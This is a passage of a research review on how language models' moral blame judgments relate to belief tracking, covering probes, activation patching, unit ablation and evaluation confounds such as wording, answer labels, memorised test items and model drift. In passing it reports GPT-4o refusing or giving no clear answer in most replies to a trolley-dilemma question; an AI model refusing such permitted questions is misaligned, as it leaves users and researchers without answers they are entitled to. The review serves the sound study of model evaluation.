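If a model's stated view of a character is kinder than its internal one, a harsh verdict may look inconsistent with the stated view but fit the internal one. Researchers could compare blame with both views, after checking that the probe used to measure the internal view responds to changes in the story. Wu and Shi checked this by adding a reason for resentment, which raised the probe's reading for the wish to harm by 0.24 and the model's rating by 0.20.

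### How researchers have located belief tracking

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains in some detail how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers simple belief questions. In the stories it uses, two characters each fill a container, for example one with beer and the other with coffee. The model then has to say what one character believes a container holds.

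The model appears to number the characters, containers and drinks by the order in which the text mentions them. Alongside each drink, it stores the numbers of its character and container. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their numbers to look up whether the answer is the first or the second drink. It then uses that position to retrieve the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

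They tested this account with activation patching. In one prompt, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. In another, it was "tea", the first drink in a different story. When they copied activations from the end of the second prompt into the first at any layer after 56, the answer changed to "tea", so by then the activations contained the word. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which was the first drink in the first prompt's story but not the correct answer to either prompt. This makes sense if the copied activations represented "the first drink" and the model then looked up that drink in the first prompt's story.

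The result is persuasive because the researchers' account predicted such an odd answer. But each experiment used only 80 cases, all of which the model already answered correctly, so the experiments describe how the model succeeds without explaining why it fails elsewhere.

When a story describes one character as able to see what the other does, the model also creates a marker for that relationship and uses it to add the other's actions to the observer's beliefs. This marker would be a good target for a patching test of blame. Researchers could copy it from a story in which Grace can see a colleague replace the sugar with poison into one in which she can't, and check whether the model's verdict changes along with its answer about what she knows.

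### Changing the representation

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* comes closest to such a test. In one story, a general allows a platoon leader to order a strike on either of two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the platoon leader knows and orders a strike on that building anyway. Models rate each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

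The researchers trained probes for five features of a person's involvement, including intention and foreknowledge (whether the person knew or should have foreseen the result). In five models, they then shifted the activations along each feature's direction just before the model gave its rating. To pass, a shift had to move significantly more than half of the ratings in the predicted direction relative to each of three baselines: the unedited model, a random shift, and a shift derived from shuffled labels.

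Intention passed for both responsibility and blame in all five models, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Foreknowledge passed for both in the two Llama models, but only for responsibility in the two Qwen models.

The result for intention is less relevant than it sounds, because the study defines intention as performing the action deliberately, whether or not the person wanted the outcome. Grace deliberately puts the powder in the coffee in all four of her stories, so intention in this sense can't contribute to the intent weight. Foreknowledge is closer to belief, since it separates the stories where Grace knows about the poison from those where she doesn't. But it also covers what a person should have foreseen, so the push may have changed perceived negligence as well as perceived knowledge.

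The failures in the Qwen models are also only weak evidence that knowledge doesn't affect their blame. A push that changed 40% of the ratings in the predicted direction would still fail the test. The push also came after the models had written out their reasoning, so it could affect only the final rating. If a model writes in its reasoning that the general didn't know and then bases its rating on that sentence, a late push would miss most of the influence of belief.

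A change in blame after an edit needs further checks before it can be attributed to belief. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), pushing models toward anger tended to raise both blame and recommended punishment when the models reasoned before answering. An edit meant to change a belief could do the same if it also made the model more hostile toward the character. Wu and Shi found that pushing Gemma toward one malevolent motive raised the ratings of both malevolent motives, so an edit aimed at one mental state can easily affect another.

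*CARD* (2026), by contrast, edited the representation of belief in four models that process images as well as text. The edits improved accuracy on questions about what characters believed and knew by 2.7 to 10.6 percentage points, but had essentially no effect on accuracy about what the characters intended. The models' answers about intentions had varied between scenarios before the edits, so they weren't always choosing the same option. A model could likewise represent Grace's mistake and answer questions about it correctly without using it to assign blame.

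### Removing belief tracking

Steering a representation shows whether it can influence a verdict, but researchers have to remove it to find out whether the model needs it. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran a removal test on pragmatics in 20 models. They looked for units whose activity differed between stories that require theory of mind, such as false-belief stories, and similar control stories. In one control story, a printed bus schedule is out of date, so it fails to match reality as a false belief does, but it isn't anyone's mental state. The researchers then set the selected units, at most 1% of the total, to zero.

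On average, removing the most responsive units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and by more than removing an equal number of the least responsive units did. It had no reliable effect on general language tests, but the drop in pragmatics was not reliably larger than the change on those tests, so the evidence that the removal was selective is limited.

Removing some of these sets of units also harmed entity tracking, which is keeping track of objects as they change or move. The shared units may therefore support following a story more than understanding minds. A model that had lost track of where the poison was would also misjudge Grace, but that wouldn't show that its blame depended on her belief.

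One of the story sets Tsvilodub and colleagues used to find units was based on the 2007 study of moral intent by Young and colleagues. Removing the units found with those stories did not reliably harm theory of mind more than removing the control units did. The researchers didn't measure moral judgment, but their method could be adapted to do so by removing the units found with false-belief stories, checking that the model can still follow a story, and then comparing its verdicts on mistaken and clumsy characters.

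If a model needs belief tracking to excuse someone who causes harm because of a false belief, then a model that loses this ability should stop excusing that person but still excuse someone who causes harm through clumsiness. If the model can no longer answer questions about beliefs but still excuses the mistaken person in new stories, it does not need belief tracking to reach that verdict.

The same stories would help interpret an edit meant to make the model treat a mistaken character as knowing the truth. The table gives the main possible results.

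| Answer about the belief | Blame for the mistaken person | Blame for the clumsy person | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Rises | Unchanged | Blame depends partly on the represented belief |
| Changes | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model represents the belief but doesn't use it for blame |
| Changes | Rises | Rises | The edit makes verdicts harsher in general |
| Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged | The edit affects blame by some route other than the reported belief |
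| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The edit probably failed |

The first result would be the best evidence that belief tracking feeds into blame, but it would not show that belief tracking is a prerequisite, since the model might also be able to excuse ignorance in other ways. The second would count against belief tracking being a prerequisite only if the unedited model excused mistaken people. A model that blames everyone who causes harm shows no leniency for belief tracking to explain, and many of the verdicts in *SimpleToM* suggest that such models are easy to find.

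## Stress tests of wording, format and task difficulty

Comparing models on a test assumes that the test is equally fair to all of them. If a small model struggles with the way a question is asked, it will score badly even if it has the ability being tested. That ability can then seem to emerge with size when larger models are only better at handling the way the questions are asked.

A researcher can test a model's grammar by checking whether it gives "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs", or by showing it both sentences and asking for the number of the correct one. Both methods test the same knowledge, but the second also requires the model to understand the question and keep to the answer format. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands.

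*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested whether these demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. Hu and Frank gave 13 base models (1 to 70 billion parameters) four kinds of task, each in an easier and a more demanding form. For grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, the easier form read off the model's probabilities and the harder one asked an explicit question. For number patterns and trick questions, the model chose between given answers in the easier form and wrote its own in the harder one.

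The gap between the two forms was larger in smaller models on every task except the trick questions, though the evidence for grammar was weak (p = 0.046). The gap also narrowed as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained, on both tasks that Hu and Frank tested across its checkpoints. In the Pythia family, it mostly stayed the same at every size.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, found a much steeper change in the base Gemma 3 models. In the seven languages with the most text online, the 1-billion-parameter model's grammar score was 47.3 percentage points higher when measured from its probabilities than when measured by asking it. The gap was only 7.0 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. Since no score can exceed 100%, the smaller model was right at most 52.7% of the time when asked, about what guessing would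 give.

A gap of this kind could produce the childhood order by itself. Suppose a study measures belief tracking from the probabilities a model assigns to "garage" and "fridge", but measures blame by asking for a rating from 0 to 100. Small models might understand beliefs and blame equally well but still fail the rating question. Belief tracking would then appear in smaller models, and blame only in larger ones.

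The method can also change which model looks best. Among the largest tuned models from six families, Gemma 4 ranked fifth when Chen and Jumelet read the models' probabilities (76.1%) and first when they asked the models (82.3%). Tuning lowered Llama 3's score by 1.7 points on one measure and raised it by 2.8 on the other, so whether tuning appears to help Llama 3 depends on the measure used.

### The same problem in children

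Infants of six to nine months look toward objects that someone names, long before they can say the words, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Researchers disagree about whether the false-belief task has the same problem. In the original experiment of the early 1980s, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues recount, no three- to four-year-old answered correctly, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. Scott and Baillargeon later argued that even children under two can pass when the task doesn't depend on complex language. Others reply that only a test in words measures an understanding of false beliefs.

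*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites several studies in which young children who would otherwise have failed showed some theory of mind when the task was less demanding. The reworded question that Nobes and colleagues used made young children's moral judgments look more mature, so the apparent gap between passing false-belief tasks and judging by intention depends partly on which moral question children are asked.

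Models often face a harder version of the test than people do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get no examples. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, by Hu and Lewis, discusses a test in which participants compare each item with the one two or three steps earlier. An earlier study took GPT-3.5's falling scores on this test as a sign of limited working memory, but a model may also fail because it has misunderstood the task.

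### Remembered verdicts

Task demands make models look less capable than they are, but familiar test items can have the opposite effect. GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from psychology experiments had correlated at 0.95 with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both sets. The table gives average ratings for four items.

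| Original → reworded | People: original | People: reworded | GPT-4o-mini: original | GPT-4o-mini: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → key | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

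Across all 30 items, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on people's answers in 160 experiments, changed by 1.25. The models' correlations with people's ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original items to 0.46–0.64 on the reworded ones.

In the beard and briefcase items, little changes except the person's aim, so the difference between the two ratings roughly measures the weight given to intent. That difference is 3.4 and 3.8 points for people, but at most 0.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The original items alone would have suggested that the model responds to intentions much as people do.

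Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording instead of similar meaning. A model may instead have read "shave" as a misprint, although the instructions warned that strange wording was not an error. Some of the new items are very strange, such as one about an elderly mosquito that misses an elevator. The evidence is also weaker for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings of the two versions were not reliably more alike than people's. All four models are well behind those of late 2026, but a developmental study has to include older and smaller models, so the problem would still affect it even if the newest models had overcome it.

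Piaget's cups and Grace's coffee are far better known than most of these items, so a model may recall the usual verdict. Swapping the intentions in Piaget's pair would help to test this. In the new version, John knows about the tray and pushes the door to smash the cups, while Henry climbs up because his mother asked him for the jam. John still breaks fifteen cups and Henry one. The table shows which boy a model should call naughtier.

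| How the model answers | Original pair | Intentions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| By intention | Henry | John |
| By outcome | John | John |
| By recalling the published answer | Henry | Henry |

Published experiments already include both versions of Grace's intention, so swapping it would be less informative than writing counterparts to her story with new settings, characters and causes of harm. If a model had an intent weight of 50 in the published stories but 15 in new ones that it followed equally well, the difference would most likely come from recall of the published ones.

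Models still benefit from practice when the stories are new. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) discuss developers who use their knowledge of a test to train a model, without including the test's questions. They don't regard this as cheating, but it distorts comparisons between models and can make an ability seem to emerge. A newer model might judge accidents better than an older one only because it was trained on more exercises of that kind. Giving every model the same practice before testing would reduce the difference.

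### Labels and yes-or-no questions

The labels on the options can change a model's answer. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". This changed 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers, 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's. For Llama 2, the new labels reversed almost all the apparent preferences about whom to save.

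The reversal happened because the set of dilemmas was unbalanced. "Case 1" saved the larger group about three times as often as "Case 2" did. A model that usually answered "Case 1" therefore seemed to favor saving more people, and switching to "(B)" seemed to reverse that preference.

Choosing by label would distort the results less in a balanced set. Suppose a model chooses by label in a fraction *q* of stories and judges properly in the rest. Its intent and outcome weights both shrink to 1 − *q* times their true size, so the intent share stays the same but becomes noisier. With *q* at 0.5, weights of 50 and 30 become 25 and 15, and the share is still 0.625. But if larger models choose by label less often, the intent weight will rise with size even if their moral judgment is the same.

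A preference for "yes" or "no", such as Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in the tuned Llama 3.1, can also look like a shift toward judging intentions. Suppose tuning makes a model 15 percentage points less likely to answer "yes" to "Should Grace be punished?" in every version of her story. The model will seem to have become more forgiving of accidents. A researcher could tell this bias from a real shift because the model will also seem more forgiving of failed attempts, and the intent share will stay roughly the same.

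*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) gives some idea of how large such biases can be. When asked whether to divert a trolley to save more people, GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" every time if the prompt listed the options as "Yes or No", and 88% of the time if it listed them as "No or Yes". It also answered "yes" in a version that reversed what the two answers meant.

### When rewording changes the ranking

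Himmelreich tested a claim that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give more utilitarian answers to such dilemmas than GPT-4o. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said "yes" only 14% of the time, but 69% of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said "yes" 99% of the time, and the difference from the reasoning models disappeared.

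In the footbridge dilemma, saving the larger group requires pushing someone to their death. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, with a margin of error of up to 10 points.

| | Describing the dilemma, asking whether to push | Only naming the dilemma, asking whether pushing is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 43 | 9 |

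GPT-4o-mini moves from joint last to first, which is too large a change to be noise. The prompts differ in content, since only the first describes the dilemma, and a person may think an act is permissible without advising it. But a study that used only one prompt would report a ranking that results from the other contradict.

Even an identical prompt can give different results on different days. GPT-4o's answer to the original trolley question was "yes" 30% of the time on March 5, 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, under the same version name. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other systems around the model. A gap of 16 percentage points between two models tested in different weeks might therefore be due only to when they were tested.

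van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, separated such effects from ordinary randomness. They gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts that people had posted on Reddit for others to judge. When they repeated a prompt unchanged, the models contradicted themselves 8.3% of the time on average. Changing a trivial detail, or adding or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, so edits of this kind add little beyond noise.

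Other changes had larger effects. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view, or without the forum's slang, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, and moving the instructions into the system message, which precedes the conversation, changed 22.5%. These effects differ between models, so they could reverse a ranking. Of the four models, GPT-4.1 changed the fewest verdicts when the point of view changed (17.2%) but the most when the instructions moved (39.0%).

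Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time when the text of the conflict changed, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. Excusable accidents naturally fit no-fault verdicts, so if the pattern carries over, wording will affect stories about accidents more than stories about deliberate harm. This could shift the intent share as well as make it noisier.

### Unpleasant text that has nothing to do with the case

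In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), four models read a short passage about something like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before making a moral choice or judgment. Unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action in clear-cut cases by more than 30 percentage points. Much of this drop came from the extra text itself, since pleasant and neutral passages also lowered the probability. Compared with a neutral passage, the largest drop in any model was just over 10 points.

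When judging other people's everyday actions, Qwen3 4B was over 15 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one, while GPT-4.1's judgments showed no reliable change. An effect that differs this much between models could easily reverse their order. But Shaw and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size or instruction tuning, so the effect is unlikely to produce a smooth developmental curve.

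Unpleasant content could still distort the outcome weight. The harmful versions of Grace's story end with a death, which is unpleasant to read about whoever caused it. If the unpleasantness alone pushes a model toward answering "wrong", part of its outcome weight doesn't reflect Grace's responsibility for the death. A version in which the coffee is harmless and the friend dies of an unrelated illness would measure that part.

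### What a theory-of-mind test measures

Hu and colleagues argue that people disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because some take it to mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others take it to mean that the model reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. The paper draws an analogy with a program that gives correct products by looking them up in a stored table, without being able to multiply.

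Hu and colleagues favour testing what computation a model uses, and describe how a model can pass for the wrong reason. For example, it may rely on the fact that forks are usually in kitchens to predict that Anne will look for her fork there. Developers of a commercial model may also train it on the items it failed, so that its score rises while its method stays the same. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend open models that nobody updates between tests.

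A model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. In one well-known test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Several models correctly said that Sam would expect chocolate, but they gave the same answer when researchers made the bag transparent. Critics took this as evidence that the models weren't tracking what Sam could see, but the new version also requires the reader to work out what transparency implies, and the emphasis on the label suggests that the label matters.

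Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on alterations like the transparent bag, though the models' scores fell further. The critics had assumed that people would find the altered version trivial. Since wording affects human scores too, a drop after rewording isn't enough to show that a model lacks theory of mind. It is more useful to compare the size of the drop in models and in people. By that standard, the transparent-bag result is still evidence against the models, but weaker than it first seemed.

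Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against overlooking side factors that can stop a capable model from succeeding, and against dismissing a method as not real competence just because people don't use it. The second warning is a reason not to require models to compute as people do. An unfamiliar method that handled new stories would pass, but a stored table of answers would still fail because it is useless for new problems.

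The choice between these standards matters more for some of the developmental predictions than for others. Matching behaviour is enough to test whether models pass belief tests before they excuse accidents, since that prediction concerns only their answers. Testing whether they excuse accidents because they track beliefs requires evidence about how they compute those answers.

### Controls for a credible comparison

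1. Measure belief and blame in the same answer format, and repeat both in a less demanding one. In base Gemma 3, the format alone was worth 47 points in the smallest model and 7 in the largest.
2. Check that each model understands the task before interpreting a low score, since the falling memory scores that Hu and Lewis discuss could have come from a misunderstanding.
3. Use new stories alongside familiar ones with the intentions swapped. GPT-4o-mini matched people on published items and then barely reacted when "shame" became "shave".
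4. Give every model the same practice with similar questions, so that earlier training on the task doesn't pass for development.
5. Balance the labels and positions of the options, and make "yes" the harsh answer in only half the questions. An unbalanced set turned Llama 2's habit of choosing one label into apparent moral preferences.
6. Fix several wordings in advance, count refusals separately, and report a ranking only if it holds across the wordings. GPT-4o-mini was joint last with one footbridge prompt and first with another.
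7. Repeat the unaltered prompts to measure noise, and use open models with fixed parameters where possible. Test any commercial models in the same sessions, because GPT-4o's answers moved by 16 points in nine days.
8. Include a version with an equally bad event that the character didn't cause, because unrelated unpleasant text made Qwen3 4B more condemning.
9. Give people the same altered stories, since they also did worse on changes that researchers had assumed were trivial.
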